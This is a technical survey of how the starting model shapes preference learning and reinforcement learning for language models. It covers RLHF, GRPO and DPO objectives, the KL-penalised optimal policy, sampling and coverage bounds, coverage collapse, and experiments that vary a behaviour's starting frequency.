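# How preference learning depends on the model it starts from

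## How feedback training works and where the starting model enters

Preference learning trains a language model on judgements of which of two or more responses is better. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. It comes late in training, after the model has processed a very large body of text, and researchers disagree about how much it can add to what the model has already learned.

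One view is that such training only strengthens what the model already does. Murphy (2025) reports in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* a general consensus that the reasoning patterns of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model known for its long chains of reasoning, were already in its earlier training text, and that reinforcement learning exposed or amplified them. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that a sufficiently informative reward can teach behaviour that the model almost never showed before. If the amplification view holds generally, preference learning cannot teach a weak starting model behaviour it lacks.

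### From text prediction to feedback

A language model produces a response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $T$ its length in tokens, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The policy $\pi$ is, for a language model, a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. Any single long response is very improbable. If each of 200 tokens has probability 0.9, the whole response has a probability of less than one in a billion. It is therefore usually more useful to track the total probability of a behaviour, such as that of all responses that reach the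 right answer or all those that decline a harmful request.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, and most language models reach preference learning by the same sequence. Pre-training comes first and produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. For InstructGPT, the base model was GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example responses, which contractors supplied for about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that outputs a number for any prompt and response. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the fine-tuned model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly, using about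 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

"Feedback training" here means any training on scores or comparisons of responses, whether or not a human made those judgments. The starting policy is the model as it is when this training begins.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns rankings into numbers. It sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The probability is 1/2 when the rewards are equal and moves toward 0 or 1 as the gap between them grows.

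### One prompt through a training step

Reinforcement learning repeats a short loop: sample responses from the model, score them, and adjust the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Take the prompt "What is 17 times 24?" and suppose the policy writes four responses, one of which reaches 408. A checking program gives that response a reward of 1 and the others 0. A method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) turns these rewards into advantages, which measure how much better each response did than its group:

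$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of the $i$-th response, $G$ is the number of responses in the group and std is their standard deviation. The correct response gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct response and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones, with a cap that discourages large changes in a single update. Had all four responses been wrong, every reward would have equalled the average, and the prompt would have taught the model nothing.

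*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a variant of PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, that uses fewer computing resources. PPO trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect, whereas GRPO uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. The size of the group therefore matters, and *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often uses many more samples per prompt than earlier methods because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

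In the arithmetic example, the score came from a checkable answer. Rewards can also come from human preferences, and this difference affects how far a weak model can get. A checker of final answers gives a sparse reward, which credits only the finished result. A reward model trained on human preferences gives any response a graded score, so four wrong answers would normally still receive four different scores. The policy would shift towards the highest-scoring one, perhaps a response with the right method and a slip in the addition. This shift is progress only if the reward model ranks wrong answers sensibly. A reward that credits partial progress is called a dense reward.

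The algorithm does not determine where a project's rewards come from. The DeepSeekMath team trained on mathematics problems with known answers but took its rewards from a learned reward model, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses a rule-based checker. Much of the best evidence on starting models comes from work with checkable answers, and findings about sparse rewards may not apply when a reward model grades every attempt.

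### The penalised objective and the DPO loss

Reinforcement learning on reward alone tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The usual remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from a fixed model, the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

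The policy being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and the reference policy is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts from $\mathcal{D}$ and responses from $\pi_\theta$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over responses $y$ that $\pi_\theta$ writes to a prompt $x$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of this KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that it keeps the policy producing the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and that it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

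Their own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. It works on a fixed set of preference pairs. For any response $y$ to a prompt $x$, let

$$h_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This log-ratio measures how far training has raised or lowered the response relative to the reference policy. The DPO loss on a single pair is then

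$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one; the other symbols keep their meanings. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs. When training starts from the reference policy both log-ratios are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$ on every pair. It falls as the preferred response gains on the rejected one. Pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly get the most weight in each update.

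*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference between reinforcement learning and standard DPO as one between online and offline training. Reinforcement learning generates new responses during training, while standard DPO uses only a fixed dataset of preference pairs.

### Where the starting policy enters

The starting policy affects feedback training in three places, most directly in sampling. A reinforcement learning run begins by scoring the starting policy's own responses, so the first updates can only select among responses it already produces. Later samples come from the updated policy, so a behaviour that was rare at first can become common in stages, provided that some intermediate behaviour earns reward.

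In most cases, the starting policy is also the reference policy. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives the initial base model or the SFT model as the typical choice. However, an iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each round, which lets the model drift further over time. The objective in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* omits the penalty for drifting from the reference.

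Finally, the starting policy often wrote the responses that people compared. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons used outputs from the supervised models, and some used outputs from later reinforcement learning models. The DPO recipe samples both responses in each pair from the reference policy. When Rafailov and colleagues reuse public preference data and the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, they first create a reference policy by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

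### Three claims that often travel together

The strong claim is that feedback training cannot produce any response to which the starting policy gives probability zero. This holds for the penalised objective when the starting policy is the reference, because the best policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that depends on reward, and zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. But standard language models compute token probabilities with a function that never outputs exactly zero, except through rounding, so the claim, though true, applies in very few cases.

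The practical claim is that behaviour which is merely rare takes too many samples to find. Whether this is true depends on the sampling budget, and on whether a success on one prompt makes success on others more likely. If one response in 20 shows the desired behaviour, a group of 64 responses will contain at least one example about 96% of the time. At one in 10,000, the figure is about 0.6%. But the DeepSeekMath training set had around 144,000 questions, and sampling 64 responses to each produces about nine million responses. A behaviour that appeared at a rate of one in 10,000 across all of them would turn up about 900 times in a single pass, and GRPO would give a lone success in a group of 64 an advantage of nearly 8.

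For rare responses, search is a bigger obstacle than the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, to 0.02. With that setting, raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in two incurs a penalty of about 0.26 units of reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of that size means people would prefer the better response 57% of the time, so a mild preference is enough to offset the penalty. But the response has to be sampled before it can be rewarded, and that takes a million samples on average. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the response's rarity, while the expected number of samples grows in direct proportion to it. Clay and colleagues accept that this kind of search fails under sparse rewards, but they argue that a dense reward lets the policy approach a rare behaviour through more common ones that earn part of the reward.

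Even if rare behaviour takes too much compute to find, it doesn't follow that every model needs a supervised stage before preference learning. Supervised fine-tuning can make the desired behaviour common enough, but so can pre-training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, went straight from a strong base model to reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

### Early experiments and their starting points

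Preference learning with deep neural networks began without language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people to compare clips of the agents' behavior, each one or two seconds long. The first clips came from an untrained policy with random parameters, and the agents had no demonstrations to learn from. With 700 human comparisons, the robot agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour.

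Training could start from a random policy here partly because people rewarded partial progress. In the driving game Enduro, random exploration seldom overtakes another car, but the human judges tended to favour any movement towards overtaking, and the resulting agent beat one trained with a comparable algorithm on the game's real score. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, they covered only what the starting policy produced. The reward model then captured only part of the goal, and some agents in the game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them.

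Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, studied the cases where a random start fails. They reasoned that an agent exploring at random produces clips too similar for it to learn much from a person's choice between them. So they first trained the policy to imitate human play and then applied preference learning. They tested nine games, three of which they chose because they are hard to explore. In two of those three, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from preferences alone but could learn with demonstrations. In Enduro, where the demonstrator played rather poorly, demonstrations made the agent perform worse.

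This is good evidence for the practical claim, but in the runs without demonstrations, a program that read the game's true score replaced the human judge. The program had no preference between two clips that both scored nothing, whereas a person might have favoured the one in which the agent was heading for the key. Ibarz and colleagues used human judges only in runs that also had demonstrations, so their results don't show how well human preferences alone would have worked.

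Building on earlier work on summarisation, Ouyang and colleagues trained general-purpose language models first by imitation and then on preferences. They prepared a separate starting policy for the reinforcement learning runs by training GPT-3 for two passes over the demonstrations, with 10% pre-training text mixed in because they found that it helped the later stage. The same model served as the reference policy. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and the three-stage sequence became the usual one. The main comparisons cover GPT-3 with and without a helpful prompt, models with supervised training only, and models with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. They do not include a model that went directly from pre-training to preference learning, so they do not test whether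 the supervised stage is necessary.

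## What the mathematics says about rare behaviour

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which shows how far training can move a policy from its reference and what happens to responses the reference policy rarely gives.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and treat the policy as a list of probabilities, one for each possible response, that must add up to one. Leaving out the prompt to keep the notation short, the objective is

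$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for finding a maximum under a constraint. Differentiating with respect to the probability of one response and setting the result to zero gives

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

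where $\lambda$ is the multiplier. It follows that $\log\pi(y)$ equals $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every response. Taking exponentials, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

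We therefore get the optimal policy $\pi^*$ by multiplying each of the reference policy's probabilities by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$ and rescaling. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) confirms this in a different way. For any policy $\pi$, the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when the two policies agree, so only $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

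The formula is much older than language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. The formula holds whether the reward comes from a checker or from a model of human preferences. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by rearranging it to express the reward in terms of the policy.

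### What the formula does to a rare response

In the formula, a response with probability zero stays at zero. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) proves that a single training update following the same rule cannot create a correct line of reasoning to which the model previously gave no probability. The paper does not claim to describe a full GRPO run.

Softmax keeps a language model's token probabilities above zero. Theorists usually assume this property. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), for example, assumes a reference policy that gives every response some probability. In practice, it matters how far a small probability can rise and what it takes to raise it.

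Dividing the formula for one response, $a$, by the formula for another, $b$, cancels the normalising sum:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid x)}\;e^{\,(r(x,a)-r(x,b))/\beta}$$

The odds of the better response therefore grow by a factor that depends only on the reward gap and $\beta$. The same equation holds for a behaviour as a whole if all responses that show it get the same reward and all other responses get a single lower reward.

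If the gap is $5\beta$, the factor is $e^5$, or about 148. A behaviour that appears in 1% of the reference policy's responses has odds of 1 to 99, which rise to about 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. A behaviour that starts at one in a million reaches only about 0.015%. To bring a behaviour to 50%, the factor must equal the starting odds against it, which requires a gap of about $4.6\beta$ for a behaviour that starts at 1% and about $13.8\beta$ for one that starts at one in a million.

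Whether $13.8\beta$ is a lot of reward depends on $\beta$. At InstructGPT's setting of 0.02, it is less than 0.3. A checker that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one creates a gap of 1, so the best policy at that setting would answer correctly almost every time, even if the reference policy did so once in a million attempts.

When two responses earn the same reward, the formula leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If the reference policy uses one method of proof nine times as often as another, and both earn the same reward, the best policy keeps the ratio at nine to one. A rare method gains on a common one only if it earns a higher reward.

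Training may also fail to reach the policy in the formula. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers right-or-wrong rewards. As $\beta$ shrinks, the ideal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to correct responses, with all their variety. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution, but it can easily learn to write one particular correct response every time. The paper predicts, though only qualitatively, that a small $\beta$ will push training towards such narrow policies.

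### How long it takes to find one

Following the set-up in *F-GRPO* (2026), take a fixed prompt, let $p$ be the probability that a single response succeeds, and draw a group of $G$ independent responses. The chance that the group contains at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^G$$

For groups of 16 samples, the chance that a group contains at least one success is about 15% when $p$, the chance that a single sample succeeds, is 1%. It is 0.16% when $p$ is one in ten thousand, and 0.0016% when $p$ is one in a million. At one in a million, the policy would generate about 62,500 groups, on average, to get one with a success. With a right-or-wrong reward, it would learn nothing from the groups without one.

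A better algorithm might not have to wait for rare responses to turn up by chance. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi examine this possibility by counting two costs separately: how many responses someone has to score, and how many the model has to generate. An algorithm that deliberately tries informative responses can keep the number of scores low even when the starting model rarely succeeds. The number of generated responses has a floor, however. Up to constant factors, it is at least

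$$\min\left\{\,C_{\mathrm{cov}},\;e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\},\qquad C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The quantity $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the largest factor by which the best policy raises any response. If it gives a correct response almost always and the reference policy gives it once in a million times, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is about a million, and the algorithm has to generate something like a million responses. The term $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ takes over when the penalty is strong, because the reweighting formula cannot raise any response by more than that factor.

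In this theory, a weak starting model needs more sampling but not necessarily more labels, which is mildly encouraging for preference learning because human comparisons usually cost more than generated text. Whether it needs more labels depends on how the algorithm explores. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that narrows the search with extra sampling from the reference policy, and it is efficient in both labels and sampling when coverage is good. They also prove that methods cannot achieve this if they only change the training objective and always explore with a policy of the kind they are training.

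The floor is a worst-case result for algorithms that learn about the model only by sampling from it. The proofs also use linear softmax policies, in which training adjusts weights on fixed features of the prompt and response, much like retraining only the last layer of a network. Foster and colleagues point to some evidence that post-training of deep models behaves similarly, but they regard the linear case as a starting point for studying real networks.

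### Measuring the coverage of a starting model

A single success rate cannot describe a model that finds some prompts easy and others nearly impossible. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a coverage profile, which depends on how many samples one can afford:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

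Here $\hat\pi$ is the model being examined, $\pi$ is a policy that does the task well, and $N$ is the sampling budget. The profile is the share of $\pi$'s responses that are at least $N$ times less likely under $\hat\pi$ than under $\pi$. Lower values mean better coverage.

Imagine 1,000 problems, each with one correct response, and a perfect policy that always gives it. A model gives the correct response with probability 50% on 700 of the problems, 1% on 200, and one in a million on 100. At $N=16$ the profile is 0.3, because on 300 problems the model's probability of giving the correct response is at least 16 times lower than the perfect policy's. At $N=1{,}000$ the profile is 0.1, and it stays there until $N$ passes a million.

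Best-of-$N$ sampling draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, its shortfall in reward relative to the good policy equals the coverage profile at $N$, so good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for the method to work. In the example, with 1,000 samples per problem, the model almost certainly finds the responses it gives 1% of the time and almost certainly misses those it gives one time in a million, so it fails on about a tenth of the problems.

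Chen and colleagues make a weaker claim about reinforcement learning. They cite evidence that current methods can fail without coverage, but say the minimal conditions for success are unclear. Best-of-$N$ samples from a fixed model, whereas reinforcement learning keeps changing the model it samples from. Those changes help if one success makes the next more likely, but hurt if they move probability away from the best responses.

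They assume that prompts come from the same distribution before and after the feedback stage. Their analysis also counts whole responses, so it can understate how often a model reaches the right answer by a route that the good policy does not take. Finally, they assume that the pre-training data contain good responses to the task reasonably often. They prove that, under that condition, learning to predict text tends to give the model good coverage too, even when its measured prediction loss on long responses is poor.

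But a lower prediction loss does not always mean better coverage. Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs, using a mixture of two kinds of graph that the model could not fit equally well. Late in training, the loss kept falling but coverage of the less common kind got worse. The checkpoint with the best coverage came from the middle of the run, so anyone choosing a starting model by its prediction loss would have picked one with worse coverage.

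### The base model barrier

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analyse how much a weak base model hinders training when the reward covers only the finished answer. In their setting, each prompt has exactly one correct response, $T$ tokens long, and the vocabulary has $k$ tokens. Training adjusts only the weights on frozen features. They assume that some choice of weights scores every correct token above its alternatives by a margin of at least $\gamma$.

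Consider the prompts on which the base model gives the correct response with probability at least $\alpha$. A variant of policy gradient, the family of methods to which PPO and GRPO belong, can raise the average probability on those prompts to $1-\varepsilon$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of reward checks it needs is of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

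The amount of training needed grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, consistent with the sampling calculation. This is practical when $\alpha$ is 1%, and it remains so if $\alpha$ shrinks only as a power of the response's length. But a model that guesses at random has $\alpha=k^{-T}$, so the training it needs grows exponentially with the length $T$. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu ran a simulation with a vocabulary of 32 and responses of 128 tokens, for which random guessing would produce a correct response about once in $10^{193}$ attempts.

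The paper defines the likelihood quantile to cover all prompts at once. When prompts are ranked by the probability that the base model answers correctly, the quantile is the probability that separates the worst share $\varepsilon$ from the rest. In the example with 1,000 problems, it is 1% at $\varepsilon=0.2$ and one in a million at $\varepsilon=0.05$. The number of reward checks grows with the inverse of this quantile, so reducing the error rate to about 20% would involve a factor of 100, and reducing it to 5% a factor of a million.

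When the quantile is no better than chance, the number of checks grows exponentially with the response's length. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, this holds for any algorithm that relies on finished-answer rewards, so a better version of GRPO would not avoid it. Better pre-training does not avoid it either. For some tasks, any pre-training method that sees too few labelled examples to reach error $\varepsilon$ leaves the model no better than chance on a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts. With enough examples, the base model already has an error rate near $\varepsilon$, which leaves little for reinforcement learning to improve.

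Step-by-step rewards remove this barrier. A process reward shows, after each token, whether the response is still correct so far, so the learner can resample each token until it gets a correct one. With $k$ possible tokens, even a model that guesses at random needs only about $k$ attempts per token, or $kT$ for the whole response. For 32 possible tokens and 128 positions, that is about 4,100 attempts instead of $10^{193}$. The base model only needs a reasonable chance of continuing a correct beginning, rather than of producing a complete correct response. This supports the argument of Clay and colleagues about dense rewards, at least when the rewards are accurate. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume that they are, and leave open how to learn such rewards efficiently.

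Their simulation behaved as the theory predicts. On the prompts where the base model had almost no chance of success, step-by-step rewards made a difference but finished-answer rewards did not. They also looked for the barrier in a real model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, by comparing it with its base version on 500 mathematics problems. Both scored zero on the hardest ones.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because each probability estimate came from only 64 responses. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has more than a one in four chance of failing all 64 attempts. The test also sampled from only the 50 most likely tokens at each step, so some responses that the model could otherwise produce had zero probability in the test.

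### Losing coverage during training

Good coverage at the start does not guarantee an efficient run, because training can destroy that coverage. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They measure coverage by the average number of samples needed to get an optimal response. For the proof, they construct a case with a single prompt and a base model that needs at most six samples on average, so a group of 16 would contain an optimal response at least about 95% of the time.

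Even so, REINFORCE, the simple method on which PPO and GRPO build, can need a number of steps that grows exponentially with $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward. Along the way, the probability of an optimal response becomes exponentially small while the expected reward keeps rising. Huang and colleagues assume exact gradients, so sampling noise does not cause the slowdown.

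The gradient of a softmax policy explains how this can happen. Give each response its own adjustable score $\theta_y$, and let $J$ be the policy's expected reward. Then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-J\big)$$

Since the response's own probability is a factor, a common response can gain faster than a rarer one that earns more.

In a made-up example, the best response has reward 1 and probability 1/6, a good response has reward 0.9 and probability 1/2, and a huge number of useless responses have reward 0 and share the remaining 1/3. The expected reward is about 0.62, so the gradient is 0.142 for the good response and only 0.064 for the best one. During training, the good response gains almost all the probability that the useless ones lose, and takes some from the best response. If the updates are small, the best response's probability falls from 1/6 to roughly 1/400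 before it begins to recover, while the expected reward climbs to about 0.9. By then the gradient for the best response is tiny, so recovery is slow. The closer the rewards of the best and good responses are, the further the best response's probability falls.

A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent this collapse in coverage. The policy can get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward only if the penalty is weak, with $\beta$ at most on the order of $\varepsilon$. In Huang and colleagues' construction, such a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after coverage has collapsed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward objective itself. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which offsets the initial advantage of common responses.

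Huang and colleagues propose instead resetting the reference to the current policy at the start of each round, as the iterative version of GRPO does. A strong penalty then keeps the policy close to where the round began, but the policy can still travel a long way over many rounds. If training solved every round exactly, the policy after $m$ rounds would be

$$\pi_m(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,m\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

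This is the reweighting formula with $\beta$ divided by $m$. If the reward gap equals $\beta$, each round multiplies the odds of a behaviour by $e$, about 2.7. A behaviour that starts at 1% then takes five rounds to pass 50%, and one that starts at one in a million takes 14. Both the expected reward and the coverage improve each round.

Real training solves each round only approximately. Huang and colleagues prove that if the errors are small enough, then on most prompts every intermediate policy gives optimal responses at least half as often as the base model did. For a version of PPO with linear softmax policies, they also show that the numbers of samples and gradient steps need to grow only in proportion to the base model's coverage coefficient, and with $1/\varepsilon^3$. This removes the exponential slowdown, but rare behaviour still requires far more training under this guarantee. Replacing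 a base model that needs six samples to produce an optimal response with one that needs a million would multiply the bound on samples and gradient steps by more than 160,000.

Online DPO samples new pairs of responses during training but normally keeps the original model as its reference. Huang and colleagues argue that it is prone to the same collapse as training on checkable answers, because its objective has the same solution as the penalised objective with a fixed reference.

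The theorem shows that coverage collapse can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training runs. Huang and colleagues expect the problem to carry over to more complex settings, but they do not measure it in a language model. Their guarantees for resets treat each response as a single unit and exclude tasks with several rounds of interaction. Practice also differs from the theory, since many recipes take only one to four gradient steps on each batch and some omit the penalty.

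### Carrying success from one prompt to another

Many of these calculations treat each prompt on its own. The reweighting formula applies to each prompt separately, the group-sampling calculation holds the prompt fixed, and the collapse theorem has only one prompt. A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one changes its responses to others. A behaviour that is too rare to find on hard problems may be common on easy ones, where it can earn reward.

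Linear softmax policies show how much this could matter. Each response has a vector of features, $\phi(x,y)$, and the log-odds between two responses depend on the weights $\theta$ and the difference between their features:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(b\mid x)}=\theta\cdot\big(\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,b)\big)$$

When training changes $\theta$, the log-odds change on every prompt. If the difference in features is the same on a hard prompt as on an easy one, the gain carries over in full. Raising a behaviour from 1% to 50% on easy prompts multiplies its odds by 99. The same factor would raise it from one in a million to about one in ten thousand on the hard prompt, even without a single success there during training. A group of 16 responses would then be about a hundred times as likely to contain a success, and training on prompts of intermediate difficulty could raise the probability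 further. The gain does not carry over if the two feature differences are perpendicular, and the behaviour becomes rarer on the hard prompt if they point in opposite directions.

The barrier theorems allow for shared weights, but their lower bounds describe the worst cases, in which sharing does not help enough. Sharing can also give only limited help in the simulation by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, because they built their prompts around 32 mutually perpendicular vectors, so part of what the model learns about one cluster of prompts does not help with the others. Problems in mathematics or everyday conversation probably have more in common than these clusters do. Real networks can also change their features during training, while the theory assumes that features stay fixed. We therefore need experiments to find out how far success on easy prompts spreads to hard ones.

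## Experiments that set how often the starting model shows a behaviour

Two models usually differ in many ways, so when one learns more from feedback than the other, the reason may have nothing to do with how often each showed the behaviour at the start. A researcher can test the effect of that starting frequency more directly by changing how often a model shows the behaviour and then giving every version the same training. Several groups have done this, nearly always with checkable answers rather than human preferences.

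### Raising and suppressing one sentence

Clay and colleagues picked a film quotation that begins "life is like a box of chocolates" and prepared three versions of each of four models. They left the first version unchanged, fine-tuned the second on film quotations, with this one making up a fifth of the examples, and trained the third to make the quotation less likely. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, which gave no reward unless a response contained the whole quotation. The first three columns below show the share of responses containing the quotation before and after that training. The last column shows the unchanged version's share after training with a dense reward instead.

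| Model | Raised | Unmodified | Suppressed | Unmodified, after dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% | 7.0% |

The comparison within each row is good evidence that the starting rate affects learning. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four models, learned nothing when it started at zero and learned the sentence perfectly when it started at 42.8%. However, the comparison doesn't quite isolate the starting rate, because the raised models had also been trained to answer with film quotations in general. A count of zero in 10,000 samples also means only that the true rate is probably below 0.03%.

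The middle cases are harder to interpret. Clay and colleagues count Qwen3-1.7B as a failure under sparse reward, but its rate rose twentyfold. Qwen2-7B improved little for about 40 training steps before improving rapidly, so the smaller model may just have needed more training.

The dense reward measured edit distance, the number of single-character changes that separate the response from the target. It helped both models that started below 1% but did nothing for those that started at zero. It also gives little incentive to fix the last mistake, because under the paper's formula a response with one wrong letter earns about 0.985 and the exact sentence earns 1.

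### How much of the answer the dense reward supplied

The same team repeated the design on a problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The task is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$. The unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered correctly in 3.92% of samples. Training raised this to 10.2% with a sparse reward and 92.2% with a dense reward.

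Solving the problem helps show what the dense reward contributed. The left side factorises as $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs in the range and the second for 51. Both counts include $(0,0)$, so the answer is $67 + 51 - 1 = 117$.

A judge model with 32 billion parameters read each response and looked for five milestones in order:

- a correct algebraic set-up, worth 0.05
- the right relationships between $x$ and $y$, worth 0.05
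- the limits on the integers, worth 0.10
- a correct count for at least one factor, worth 0.15
- subtracting the double-counted pair, worth 0.25.

A final answer of 117 earned the full reward of 1, and 118 earned 0.6. The reward function also penalised repetitive reasoning and leaving out the answer box.

So the reward contained a worked solution and the most likely mistake. The policy still had to write the steps, and Clay and colleagues found that it combined the steps in ways that differed from the solution used for fine-tuning. But someone who could write this reward could also have written a demonstration. The team also trained and tested the policy on just one problem, so the 92.2% doesn't show that it improved on any other.

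The version with the correct answer suppressed scored 0% with either reward. Under the dense reward, its average reward still rose to about 0.6, the amount given for the answer 118 or for reaching all five milestones without a correct answer. The policy seems to have recovered most of the method but not the suppressed answer.

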